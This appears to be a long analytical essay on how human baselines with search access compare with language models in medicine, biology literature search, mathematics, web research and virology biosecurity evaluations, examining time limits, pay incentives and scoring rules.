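If test cases have never been published, doctors can search without finding the answers. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) used six cases based on real patients, from a collection that researchers have kept private for this purpose. In late 2023 they gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through as many cases as they could. All could use their normal references, such as UpToDate and Google, and half could also use GPT-4.

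Goh and colleagues gave doctors points for plausible diagnoses, for evidence for and against each one, for the final diagnosis and for sensible next steps. The median score was 74% for doctors with references alone and 76% for those who also had GPT-4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 scored 92% when the researchers gave it the cases directly. These scores aren't comparable with McDuff and colleagues' percentages, because a doctor can earn most of the points and still miss the disease.

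A related trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, gave 92 doctors five cases about how to treat a patient, where there is often no single right answer. This time, doctors who had GPT-4 as well as their references scored higher than those with references alone.

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, later gave the cases from both trials to o1-preview, a newer OpenAI model, and compared its scores with the doctors' earlier ones:

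| Median score | Doctors with references | Doctors with references and GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone | o1-preview alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six diagnosis cases | 74% | 76% | 92% | 97% |
| Five treatment cases | 34% | 41% | 42% | 86% |

These comparisons are fairer to doctors than Microsoft's because the doctors had the tools they use at work, but they are still based on very few cases. Brodeur and colleagues estimate that o1-preview outscored doctors with references by 20 points on the six diagnosis cases, with a margin of error from just below zero to 41 points. Its 49-point lead on the treatment cases is too large to be due to chance.

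In the letter *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd argues that the gap on the treatment cases can't be cleanly attributed to the model being better than the doctors. The title points to one possible reason. If markers give a point for each sensible step, a model that lists twelve steps will tend to outscore a doctor who lists only the four she considers important, even if her medical judgement is just as good. Search wouldn't help her, because she doesn't lack information.

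The published version of Brodeur and colleagues' paper appeared in *Science* in April 2026. Raj Manrai, one of the researchers, said that the model outperformed "our very large physician baseline" (KIOS, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors*, 2026). That baseline combines several groups who did different tasks. The largest group, 553 doctors and other practitioners, estimated the probability of disease in five primary care cases. For that task, the 2024 paper reports mainly that o1-preview did about as well as GPT-4. The size of the combined group is therefore a poor guide to how strong the evidence is for any one comparison.

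Brodeur and colleagues also tested o1, the finished version of the model, on the records of 79 real emergency patients at a Boston hospital. At the first assessment, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in 65.8% of cases, while two senior doctors did so in 54.4% and 48.1%. By the time of admission, when much more was known, the scores were 79.7%, 75.9% and 68.4%. The model's lead over the better doctor fell from nine patients to three. Records like these would suit a study of the search gain, because doctors could search freely without finding the answer. Another of the researchers, Adam Rodman, told KIOS that the model would probably have done worse on the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

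### What the trials leave unmeasured

None of the trials that allowed doctors their usual references included a group working from memory, so they can't show how much the references helped. They measure what a language model adds for people who can already search, and their results conflict. GPT-4 added 2 points in Goh and colleagues' trial, while doctors using AMIE finished 7 points ahead of those using search in McDuff and colleagues' trial. This may be partly because McDuff and colleagues loaded each case into AMIE and suggested a first question, while Goh and colleagues left doctors to work out how to use GPT-4.

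Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes Goh and colleagues' trial as the only randomised one on open-ended diagnosis, but McDuff and colleagues also assigned the tools at random and found a benefit. Sánchez's broader conclusion, that researchers have to measure how doctors do with a model and can't infer it from the model's own accuracy, is better supported. Doctors using AMIE still scored 7 points below AMIE alone. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026), a trial among mostly kidney specialists, calls the evidence that models help doctors diagnose "limited and mixed".

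Some new trials still compare doctors using a model with doctors working unaided. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), doctors talked to a simulated patient either with an AI assistant or without any outside diagnostic aid. Any improvement measured this way includes whatever benefit the doctors would have gotten from a textbook.

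Members of the public seem to get even less from a model than doctors do. Newsmax's *Study* (2026) describes an Oxford experiment in which 1,298 people in Britain read about medical scenarios, from a common cold to a bleed on the brain, and decided what to do. Three language models identified the relevant conditions 94.9% of the time when researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People who used the models identified them less than 34.5% of the time, no better than people who relied on a web search, the health service's website or their own experience. Model users often left out details the model needed. One person describing symptoms of a brain bleed mentioned the "worst headache ever", and the model told them to go to hospital. Another called it a "terrible" headache, and the model advised lying down in a dark room.

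## Researchers and web searchers against models

The doctors in McDuff and colleagues' study searched for about seven minutes per case. Studies outside medicine have given people with web access from 12 minutes to a week and paid them in different ways. These choices can determine whether a model appears to beat people or only match them.

### A week for biology questions

FutureHouse gave people the most time, up to a week for each quiz of 20 questions. The quizzes drew on LitQA2, the set of biology questions whose answers lie deep inside single papers. One question asks which of four shapes a particular amino acid takes in a fluorescent protein called mSandy2. The nine participants had or were pursuing biology PhDs and could use the internet and their institutions' journal subscriptions. FutureHouse asked them not to use ChatGPT or Claude but could not enforce this.

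Participants could decline a question by answering "insufficient information", so a single score can't describe how well they did. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Engineering Blog*, use two:

accuracy = right answers / questions asked

precision = right answers / questions answered

Declining a question instead of answering it incorrectly raises precision but leaves accuracy unchanged. FutureHouse's agent, PaperQA2, declined far more often than the biologists did. The counts below are calculated from the two percentages and rounded.

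| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists | 68 | 24 | 8 | 67.7% | 73.8% |
| PaperQA2 | 66 | 11 | 23 | 66.0% | 85.2% |

On LitQA2, PaperQA2 outperformed the biologists only in precision, although the title of the paper that introduced it calls its work "superhuman". The biologists' accuracy was 1.7 points higher, but this difference means little because they gave 266 answers in total, and chance alone could move their accuracy by five or six points either way. The 11-point difference in precision is too large to be explained by chance.

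Rodriques (2024) claimed in *PaperQA2*, FutureHouse's announcement of the agent, that it had "higher accuracy" than biologists with PhDs. The revised paper finds no significant difference in accuracy. Rodriques may have meant "accuracy" in its everyday sense, and the paper's precision results would then support his claim, but a reader who knows the paper's definitions would be misled.

Precision still matters because a wrong answer can be worse than none. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses w points. Over 100 questions, the biologists would score 67.7 − 24.0w and PaperQA2 would score 66.0 − 11.5w. PaperQA2 scores higher if w is above about 0.14, that is, if a wrong answer does more than about a seventh as much harm as a right one does good. Most researchers who plan experiments around what they read would probably put the harm much higher.

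However, FutureHouse's payments gave the biologists a reason to guess when they were unsure, rather than to aim for precision. They received $3 to $6 for each question they completed, plus a bonus for each correct answer. That bonus equalled the base payment if their overall score was at least 80%, half the base payment if it was between 60% and 80%, and $1 if it was below 60%. On a 20-question quiz with a base payment of $6, 15 right answers would earn a total bonus of $45, and 16 would earn $96. Participants lost no more money by answering wrongly than by declining to answer. PaperQA2, by contrast, was instructed to say that it couldn't answer if it had too little evidence.

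Some of the difference in precision may therefore come from the instructions and the pay. If both sides had guessed at random among four options whenever they declined to answer, the biologists would have scored about 70% and PaperQA2 about 72% on both accuracy and precision. These estimates are rough because questions differ in their number of options and "insufficient information" is sometimes the right answer. A fairer test of precision would fine people for wrong answers.

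### How long the biologists worked

FutureHouse says its comparison placed no restrictions on people's time, but the biologists' pay suggests that they used very little of the week. They earned an average of $50 to $100 an hour, based on their own estimates of the time they spent. Each question paid $3 to $12, and some participants received another $150 for finishing a quiz, worth up to $7.50 per question. At those rates, a typical question took about 2 to 23 minutes.

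Paying by the question gives people a reason to hurry. Someone who spends two hours finding one hard answer earns a few dollars and could have completed ten other questions in that time. The 67.7% is therefore good evidence of what biologists find working at a normal professional rate, but weak evidence of what they could find in a week.

FutureHouse also ran a third round of quizzes, in which several people scored above 90% on questions where the average had been 66.3%. Some of the older questions had been on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and other websites had copied them, so participants could now find the answers with a simple Google search. FutureHouse excluded that round's human answers to all 147 older questions. PaperQA2 didn't use Google, so the leak raised only the human scores. If FutureHouse hadn't noticed, it might have concluded that the biologists were far better than its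 agent.

### Two other comparisons with biologists

The word "superhuman" in the title also covers writing encyclopaedia articles. FutureHouse built WikiCrow, a version of PaperQA2 that writes Wikipedia-style summaries, and had biologists check statements from WikiCrow and Wikipedia without knowing which source each came from. Rodriques reports that WikiCrow's summaries were more accurate on average than the articles people had written. Because the comparison used finished articles, nobody controlled how long Wikipedia's volunteers spent on them or what they consulted. An article on an obscure gene may have had very little attention. The result is therefore stronger evidence for using WikiCrow to improve such articles than for thinking it is more accurate than a biologist who sets out to write a good one.

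A third version, ContraCrow, looks for claims in biology papers that other papers contradict. FutureHouse gave experts the same 15 passages that ContraCrow had used for each claim and asked whether the evidence contradicted it. One expert volunteered that this was the hardest task FutureHouse had set. Pairs of experts agreed with each other on 75.5% of claims, but experts agreed with ContraCrow on only 60.4%, where about 50% would be expected by chance. FutureHouse suspects that ContraCrow was overconfident. It was clearly a less reliable substitute for an expert than another expert would be, even though no one had to search for the passages. It can, however, check every claim in a paper against the literature, which few people would have the patience to do.

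### Four and a half hours for mathematics

Epoch AI's mathematics contest gave eight teams internet access and four and a half hours to solve 23 FrontierMath problems. Each team solved three to six problems (13% to 26%), and the average was 19%, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's o4-mini solved five (22%), which was less than one problem above the average and one fewer than the best team. Together, the teams solved eight problems (35%), including all five that o4-mini solved.

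If the teams' successes had been independent, the combined score would have been about 80%. It was only 35%, so the teams must have solved mostly the same problems. More teams of the same kind would probably have added little, but specialists with subject expertise the teams lacked might have added more.

The prizes may also have lowered the human score, which Epoch AI reported as the percentage of problems solved. It paid $1,000, $800 and $400 to the top three teams, but ranked them by points. Each of the 16 advanced problems was worth two points and each of the seven general ones was worth one, with an extra point for every subject in which a team solved something. A team that solved three advanced problems in three subjects would earn nine points and beat a team that solved five general problems, which would earn six. This was a reasonable way to get answers from a range of subjects, as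 Epoch AI wanted, but it meant that teams weren't competing to solve the most problems.

Time was probably a more serious constraint. A team that worked through the problems one at a time would have had under 12 minutes for each. If its four or five members divided the problems among themselves, one person could spend about 50 minutes on each. Participants who answered a survey afterwards had spent about 40 minutes on average on their favourite problem, while o4-mini took roughly 5 to 20 minutes per problem. Epoch AI thinks people might have done substantially better with more time.

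Epoch AI also estimated how people would do on the full benchmark, where 40% of the problems are at research level, compared with 70% in the contest. Reweighting the results for this difference raises the average team's score to about 30% and the combined score to 52%, and Epoch AI suggests a human baseline of 30% to 50%. But the same adjustment would give o4-mini about 37%, and it scored only 19% on the full benchmark. Epoch AI thinks this may be because the contest's easier problems were unusually easy for their level. If that helped people as much as it helped the model, the human range should also fall by about half, to between 15% and 27%. o4-mini's score would then be within the human range, as it was in the contest.

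The contest therefore suggests that o4-mini was roughly as good as a strong team working for an afternoon. Epoch AI thought models would likely be clearly above the 30% to 50% range by the end of 2025, so the result is weak evidence of how people compare with later models.

### Half an hour for Korean web questions

Mathematical skill matters much less for most web questions, where the searcher mainly needs time. One item in *K-BrowseComp* starts from question 29 of a mock university entrance exam held in June 2018. The solver must identify the poet whose work appears there, find the tenth collection the poet published while alive, and name its thirteenth poem. Each step is easy to understand, but a mistake at any of them could use up the half hour.

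Four native Korean speakers shared 60 such questions, with one attempt and 30 minutes for each. GPT-5.5 had already answered the same questions, using up to ten searches per question:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9 | 7 | 44 | 15.0% | 56% |
| GPT-5.5 | 26 | 24 | 10 | 43.3% | 52% |

GPT-5.5 had nearly three times the accuracy of people, but people were right slightly more often when they answered. The difference in precision could easily be due to chance, since people gave only 16 answers. Still, it is the opposite of the result on LitQA2, where PaperQA2 declined more often than people and had higher precision. In the GPT-5.5 comparison, people ran out of time on most questions, and the model tended to answer whether or not it was right.

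People left 44 questions unanswered, so their accuracy could have been anywhere from 15%, if they had eventually solved none of these, to 88%, if they had solved them all. A model that scores 43% could therefore be much better or much worse than a patient searcher.

The 15% also depends on which questions people received. Half came from a set of 300 written by Korean speakers, and half from a set of 100 written by an AI agent. On the human-written questions, people got 1 of 30 right and GPT-5.5 got 15. On the AI-written ones, people got 8 of 30 and GPT-5.5 got 11. The researchers had kept an AI-written question only if two smaller models failed on it, so that set is hard for models but not necessarily for people. If the sample had matched the 3-to-1 ratio of the full sets, people would have scored about 9% and GPT-5.5 about 47%.

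The 44 unsuccessful attempts took 22 hours, and the other 16 took at most eight more. People therefore spent between 2.4 and 3.3 hours for each right answer.

### Twelve minutes for tasks that take an hour or more

*VeriWeb* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a more extreme example, with 302 research tasks whose answers people found on the public web. A typical task requires finding several connected facts, such as the earliest known warship to sink on its maiden voyage, the year it sank, the year of its salvage, its location, the museum that displays it, and the name of an anchor-related object in the museum's collection.

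The people who wrote the answers usually worked in sessions of one to two hours and received $50 per task. Two teams of reviewers then checked the answers and sent back any that needed correction. Liu and colleagues later recruited five other people to attempt 50 of the tasks for $20 each, with a limit of 12 minutes per task. They chose this limit because commercial "deep research" agents, which search the web and write up what they find, usually took about that long.

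Nobody completed any of the tasks. This isn't surprising, because the original solutions averaged about 272 recorded actions, such as clicks, scrolls and keystrokes. Even someone who already knew the steps would have to act every 2.6 seconds to repeat a solution of that length in 12 minutes, which leaves almost no time to read.

People found some of the facts they were asked for. Liu and colleagues measured the percentage of each answer that was correct and sorted the tasks into five levels by how well agents had done on them. Level 1 contains tasks that at least one agent had completed, and level 5 contains tasks on which no agent had made any progress.

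| Percentage of the answer correct | Usual time | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12 minutes (limit) | 47 | 40 | 15 | 6 | 1 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, deep research | 12 minutes | 93 | 47 | 24 | 1 | 0 | 33 |
| GPT-5 with a simple search tool | 4 minutes | 80 | 58 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 29 |
| o3 in a team of agents | 40 minutes | 69 | 62 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 28 |
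| GPT-5 in a team of agents | 40 minutes | 17 | 15 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Even with so little time, people averaged a higher score across the five levels than 10 of the 20 agents tested, and tied with another. They outscored several agents that typically spent 40 minutes on a task. The best agents scored well above them, mostly because of the level 1 tasks. All of these agents date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

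Liu and colleagues treat human performance without a time limit as close to 100% because people wrote all the answers. But the people who wrote an answer key will agree with it. They could also reword the intermediate questions as they worked and correct their answers after review, neither of which a test-taker can do. Review also missed at least one mistake. In the published solution to the warship task, one table lists 1906 as the year the liner *Lusitania* sank, but it sank in 1915. The error doesn't affect the final answer, the Swedish warship *Vasa*. To find out how well people do in two hours, researchers would need to give the tasks to new people with that time limit.

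### How the human score changes with time

Earlier, S stood for the score of a person who can search. These studies suggest replacing that single number with a curve, S(t), the percentage of questions the person answers correctly with t minutes for each. A study with one time limit measures one point on the curve.

Suppose people find 10% of the answers on a test within 12 minutes, 20% within half an hour, 40% within two hours and 60% within a day. A model that scores 45% beats people at every limit up to two hours and loses to them at a day. Either result alone would be correct but a poor summary. Reporting how long people need to match the model, which in this example is between two hours and a day, would be more useful.

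People who keep looking can solve some of the questions in BrowseComp, the English-language benchmark on which the Korean questions were modeled. *K-BrowseComp* describes it as a set of questions that people with a web browser can't solve within two hours. But the people in Fan and colleagues' study, who had to search for at least two hours before giving up, solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried. Some may have needed longer than two hours, so failing to solve a question in that time doesn't mean that people can't solve it.

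People scored 3% on the human-written Korean questions after half an hour and 30% on BrowseComp after two hours or more. The questions and the people were different, so the difference in scores can't be attributed to time alone. None of the studies gave similar people the same questions under different time limits.

Researchers could get most of the curve of score against time limit from a single experiment by setting a long limit and recording when each person submits each answer. The score at 30 minutes is the percentage of questions that people had answered correctly by then. This would slightly understate their score under a real 30-minute limit, because people with more time have no reason to submit their best guess at minute 29. A small second group with the 30-minute limit would show how large the difference is.

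Models may also improve with more time, but not in the same pattern as people. Epoch AI cites work on machine-learning tasks in which AI systems stopped improving after a while and people kept improving. *K-BrowseComp* offers limited evidence on search: doubling the number of searches from 10 to 20 lowered one model's score by a point and raised another's by four. GPT-5.5 also used more searches on questions it got wrong (about nine on average) than on those it got right (about seven). These results suggest that the models' mistakes weren't mainly due to stopping too soon, though they don't show that extra searches are useless, since harder questions naturally take more of them. If people gain more from extra time than models do, models will look better against people under short time limits than under long ones.

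### What pay and skill do to the curve

How long people search depends on how they are paid as well as on the time limit. The LitQA2 biologists had a week but were paid by the question, so they had good reason to stop after a few minutes. Fan and colleagues paid by the hour, which removes the reason to hurry but gives people little reason to try hard. A bonus for correct answers would encourage effort, but it would also encourage guessing unless wrong answers are penalized.

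None of these studies varied the pay while keeping the questions and the time the same, so the effect of pay on the scores is unknown. A researcher could measure it cheaply by offering half the participants $2 for each correct answer and the other half $20, and recording how long both groups searched and how much they found. If the scores barely differed, later studies could pay participants less.

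Skill also changes the curve, and more time doesn't always make up for a lack of it. A native Korean speaker who hasn't found the poem after half an hour might well find it in the second hour, but a number theorist who can't solve a topology problem might need months of study first. This is why the missing specialists matter so much in Epoch AI's contest, and why "people with web access" is an incomplete description of a baseline. On a test like VeriWeb, where participants needed only a bachelor's degree, a professional researcher or librarian might find much more in the same 12 minutes.

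### Choosing a fair time limit

Liu and colleagues gave people as long as the agents usually took. That is reasonable when an answer is urgent, because someone who needs a fact within 12 minutes wants to know whether she or the agent is more likely to find it by then. But the limit depends on the agent. She would get 4 minutes against GPT-5 with a simple search tool and 40 against a team of agents, even though most of those teams did worse. Faster computer chips would also shorten her time and lower her score, so the model could become "superhuman" without answering any more questions correctly.

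A limit could instead give both sides the same budget. PaperQA2 cost $1 to $3 per question. At the biologists' rate of $50 to $100 an hour, that would buy between 36 seconds and about three and a half minutes of a person's time, barely enough to find the right paper. It would be just as fair to raise PaperQA2's budget to match the biologists'. The $12 that a biologist could earn for a correct answer would pay for at least four runs, which FutureHouse could have used to check whether the agent gave the same answer each time. This comparison would matter to a buyer with thousands of questions, but it is weak evidence of which side can find more, and it goes out of date whenever prices change.

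The remaining option is to give people as long as they would spend on the question in their jobs. This suits an employer who wants to know what would change if staff used the model. The right time limit then depends on the job. A doctor between appointments may have seven minutes, while a biologist choosing a target for a two-year project could reasonably spend a week in the library.

Working practice can also be estimated from what an answer is worth. It makes sense to continue searching as long as

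(chance of finding the answer in the next hour) × (value of the answer) > cost of an hour's work

If an hour of searching costs $50 and the answer is worth $100, the searcher should give up once her chance of finding it in the next hour falls below one half. If the answer is worth $5,000, she should continue until the chance falls below 1%. People solved 1 in 30 of the human-written Korean questions in half an hour, so she would probably never start on one worth $100 but might spend days on one worth $5,000.

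## Internet-only comparison groups in biology studies

Governments and AI companies worry that a language model could help someone with little training do dangerous biological work. Anyone who wants to learn biology already has search engines, online textbooks and videos, so the risk depends on how many people would succeed with the model who would have failed without it. Showing that the model outscores a biologist doesn't measure this, so researchers usually compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet.

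These studies aim to measure T − S in the notation used earlier, the amount a model adds for people who can already search. A model can know more than anyone and still add little if beginners could have found the same advice online or if they get stuck on something it can't help with. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes how SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, moved from asking "does the model know biology" to asking whether it expands harmful capabilities.

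This reasoning relies on the internet being available to everyone, but anyone can now download a capable language model too. A company releasing a new model could argue that its comparison group should have access to older models, so that the study measures what the new release adds. But if every company did this, each might find only a small addition even if the total over several years was large. An internet-only comparison group measures that total.

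### The Virology Capabilities Test

Much of the evidence comes from written tests, which are far cheaper than laboratory trials. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure how well a model can help with practical problems in virology. Each question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed the questions, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer with a web search. That left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image.

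For the human baseline, virologists answered questions matched to their declared specialties. They could use the internet, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) add in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that the virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except language models and colleagues.

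The virologists averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. Because each virologist saw only some of the questions, SecureBio also compared o3 with each of them on the same questions. o3 outscored 94% of the roughly three dozen virologists, or all but perhaps two. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, had already beaten the median virologist.

These questions are hard to answer by searching because they require knowledge that people seldom write down. Virologists pick up much of it in lab meetings and hallway conversations. A searcher who doesn't know what an odd image shows will also struggle to describe it in a search query.

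A model trained mostly on text can't have learned much that nobody wrote down. SecureBio says the knowledge is scattered through papers, forums and patents, and that the model has combined the pieces. If so, the pieces are online, but half an hour is too short for a person to find and assemble them, and someone with a month might do much better.

No group of virologists took the test from memory, so it is unknown how much searching improved virologists' scores. The gain may be small, since SecureBio had removed the questions on which searching helped non-experts most.

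### Why the experts scored so low

The specialists' score of 22% in their own field is surprisingly low next to the 65% that GPQA's experts scored, but the two tests have different formats. GPQA's experts had to choose one of four options. Each VCT question lists between four and ten statements, and the test-taker must select every correct statement and no incorrect ones to get any credit.

If someone judges each statement correctly with probability p, and the judgements are independent, the score on questions with n statements is

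score = pⁿ

If a question has six statements and earns a mark only when all six are judged correctly, the experts' score of 22% corresponds to judging about 78% of statements correctly, and o3's 44% corresponds to about 87%. Random guessing would get 50% of the statements right but earn only 1.6% of the marks. The strict scoring therefore explains much of why the experts' score is so low, and why o3's score is twice as high when its accuracy per statement is only nine points higher. It doesn't explain why o3 did better, since the same rule applied to both.

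The answer key may be another reason. A few virologists agreed on each answer, and SecureBio interprets the results as showing that individual experts are worse than it expected at identifying that consensus. A virologist whose laboratory solves a problem in a different way that works can still be marked wrong. SecureBio also found a few cases where models' answers consistently differed from the key, and says that expert knowledge is becoming a less reliable standard.

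Testing experts in teams would help show whether the questions are unreasonable or one person's experience is too narrow. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* describes a $37,000 grant for such a study in March 2025. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that by 2026 the latest models were scoring 55% to 61%, "on a par with" teams of top virologists. If teams score that high, people can answer most of the questions, and the 22% mainly reflects how little of the field any one specialist has worked in. It would also mean that o3, at 43.8%, did better than almost any single virologist but worse than a good team.

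Low effort is harder to rule out. The virologists clearly weren't choosing at random, because they scored about four times as high as novices with internet access, whom Zhang and colleagues tested separately. But a specialist who can't find an answer within a few minutes may guess and move on. SecureBio's later *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tasks done on a computer, gave biologists with a PhD or similar experience up to five hours per task, but it paid them $200 for each one they finished, whether or not they got it right. The organisers used screenshots to check that the biologists weren't using AI, and compared their submissions with answers from models.

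### Newer models and related tests

Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. The best score on the VCT's text-only questions rose more than fourfold over that period, and o3 scored twice as high as the virologists. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company Reflection compares its model, Beam, with 12 others that anyone can download, using 107 text-only questions from a revised version of the VCT. Experts with internet access had scored 21.1% on these questions. Without any tools, GLM-5.2 scored highest at 56.4%, and Beam scored 52%.

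The models' lead is similar on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT), which has the same format. Its 100 questions cover practical work with pathogens that worry biosecurity experts. SecureBio says that a score of 31% exceeds the median expert's, again on questions matched to each person's specialty. All 13 models in the Beam report scored between 48.3% and 61%. This doesn't show that the models beat every expert, because the comparison is only with the median.

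Not every model scores far above the experts. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that an open model for programming scored about as well as they did on both tests. Refusals also make some leading models' scores harder to interpret. In a 2026 evaluation, SecureBio found that Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on the HPCT and a related test of molecular biology. They scored highest on the questions they answered, but those may have been easier than the ones they refused.

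The strict format can't fully explain the models' lead, because they also lead on World-Class Biology, a SecureBio test with free-form answers. The Beam report gives a top score of 47.9%, while SecureBio says that a score of 14% is above the average for biologists with PhDs. However, language models graded the models' answers, so the scores are less comparable than those on a test with fixed options.

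LAB-Bench, from FutureHouse, is a broader collection that includes LitQA2, on which biologists with up to a week per quiz got 68% right. For another part, ProtocolQA, the question writers introduced errors into published laboratory procedures, and the test-taker chooses the correction that would fix each one. *LABBench2* (2026) reports that ProtocolQA was very difficult for models when it came out, even though it was multiple choice. Its own version uses longer procedures and sometimes asks models to find the error directly. Other tests will need similar replacements. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many tasks in biology benchmarks no longer provide useful information about what models can do.

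### Novices with models on written and computer tasks

None of these scores measures how much a model helps someone. Zhang and colleagues therefore had novices attempt questions from eight biology-related sets, some with language models and some with only the internet. Ten people without a scientific background answered mostly written questions over two months, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, were each assigned one condition and did longer tasks on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The internet-only participants had to use a search view that leaves out AI summaries.

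| | Novices with the internet | Novices with models | Experts with the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |

On both of those tests, novices with models scored higher than experts searching in their own specialties. On the molecular biology test, the experts scored higher, with 32.5% against the novices' 25.3%. Across all the tasks, Zhang and colleagues say models made novices 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4, from about 5% to just over 17%.

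Much of this gain may have come from novices passing on the models' answers. The best model alone scored higher than novices using models on most of the sets, including LAB-Bench, where it scored 60.5% and they scored 42.2%. Novices who deferred more to the models also tended to do better. Humanity's Last Exam was an exception, as novices using models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%, but some participants had found questions from that exam online, which might have raised their scores.

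The internet-only novices may also have scored below their potential. Most people doing written tasks were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers. As Zhang and colleagues note, this gave them little reason to cheat, but also little reason to spend another hour searching.

On one long virology problem, novices with only the internet scored 58.2% and those with models scored 53.4%, which is not a meaningful difference. The researchers had given both groups the published paper that the problem was based on. They suggest that this turned the task from finding the right source into interpreting it, and left less for models to add. That would fit the idea that models mainly save people from searching, but the result is weak evidence for it because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions and models sometimes refused to help.

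### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such gains carry over to physical work. The non-profit Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. They had to work out for themselves how to complete five tasks that together model the production of a virus. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

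The organisers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They enforced this difference more strictly than in most of the studies described so far, supplying the computers and blocking AI websites, AI summaries in search results, email and messaging. Participants could read discussion forums but not post. Four people in the internet group admitted occasionally using AI to study, but excluding them didn't change the conclusions. Staff judged the samples without knowing which group they came from.

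Five people in the internet group completed the three core tasks (6.6%), compared with four in the group with models (5.2%). Two more successes with models would have reversed the order. People with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. Chance could explain that gap, which was larger among people who attended nearly every session. People with models also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

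The results look very different from those on written and computer tasks:

| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| A design task from ABC-Bench | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Growing cells in the laboratory | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| All three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

One of the models available in the laboratory was o3, which had outscored 94% of virologists with search access on the VCT. A model can therefore outscore experts who can search and still give no measurable benefit to beginners who can search, at least on the trial's main measure.

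### Why the test scores and the laboratory results differ

The trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that completing all three tasks means succeeding at each in turn, so one or two lucky participants can change the result. If models made success at each task 1.2 times as likely, completing all three would be about 1.7 times as likely (1.2³). That would have meant about nine successes instead of five, a difference that a trial of this size could easily miss.

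Chance probably doesn't explain the whole contrast. Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks and estimated that models make success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Even the top of that range is below the 3.4-fold rise in accuracy that Zhang and colleagues found. But the two ratios aren't fully comparable, because the baselines differed. More than half of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, so even a 100% success rate with models would have been only 1.8 times as high. The baseline accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' novices was 5%, which left far more room for improvement.

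That high starting point suggests another explanation, which is that the internet is more useful for learning laboratory basics than for answering VCT questions. SecureBio removed questions that non-experts could answer by searching, but the laboratory work still included parts that a beginner could learn from a video. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any other resource, including any single model. A test that excludes everything search can answer will exaggerate how much a model helps someone who can search.

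Hong and colleagues also suggest that written tests don't capture hands-on skill, which people may learn better by watching than by reading. The popularity of YouTube supports this. But the team had expected beginners to find growing cells difficult for this reason, and both groups did much better than expected.

Novices may also fail to get the help a model could give. Experts write the questions in tests like the VCT and include the relevant details in technical language. A beginner may not know which details matter or notice when an answer is wrong. In the trial, 40% of people with models never uploaded an image, although images are central to much of the VCT. Using the models more doesn't seem to have helped, since heavier users were not clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to think the models helped them less, while people without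 them came to think models would have helped more.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, attribute more of the participants' failures to the models. With colleagues at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, they examined participants' conversations and notebooks from one of the core tasks. Before any hands-on work, participants had to choose the right materials from a list and the right method for combining them, which a model should in principle be able to do from text alone. The original analysis counted 56 people with models as having requested the right materials, but only 12 of them went on to succeed, which suggested that hands-on skill was the main obstacle.

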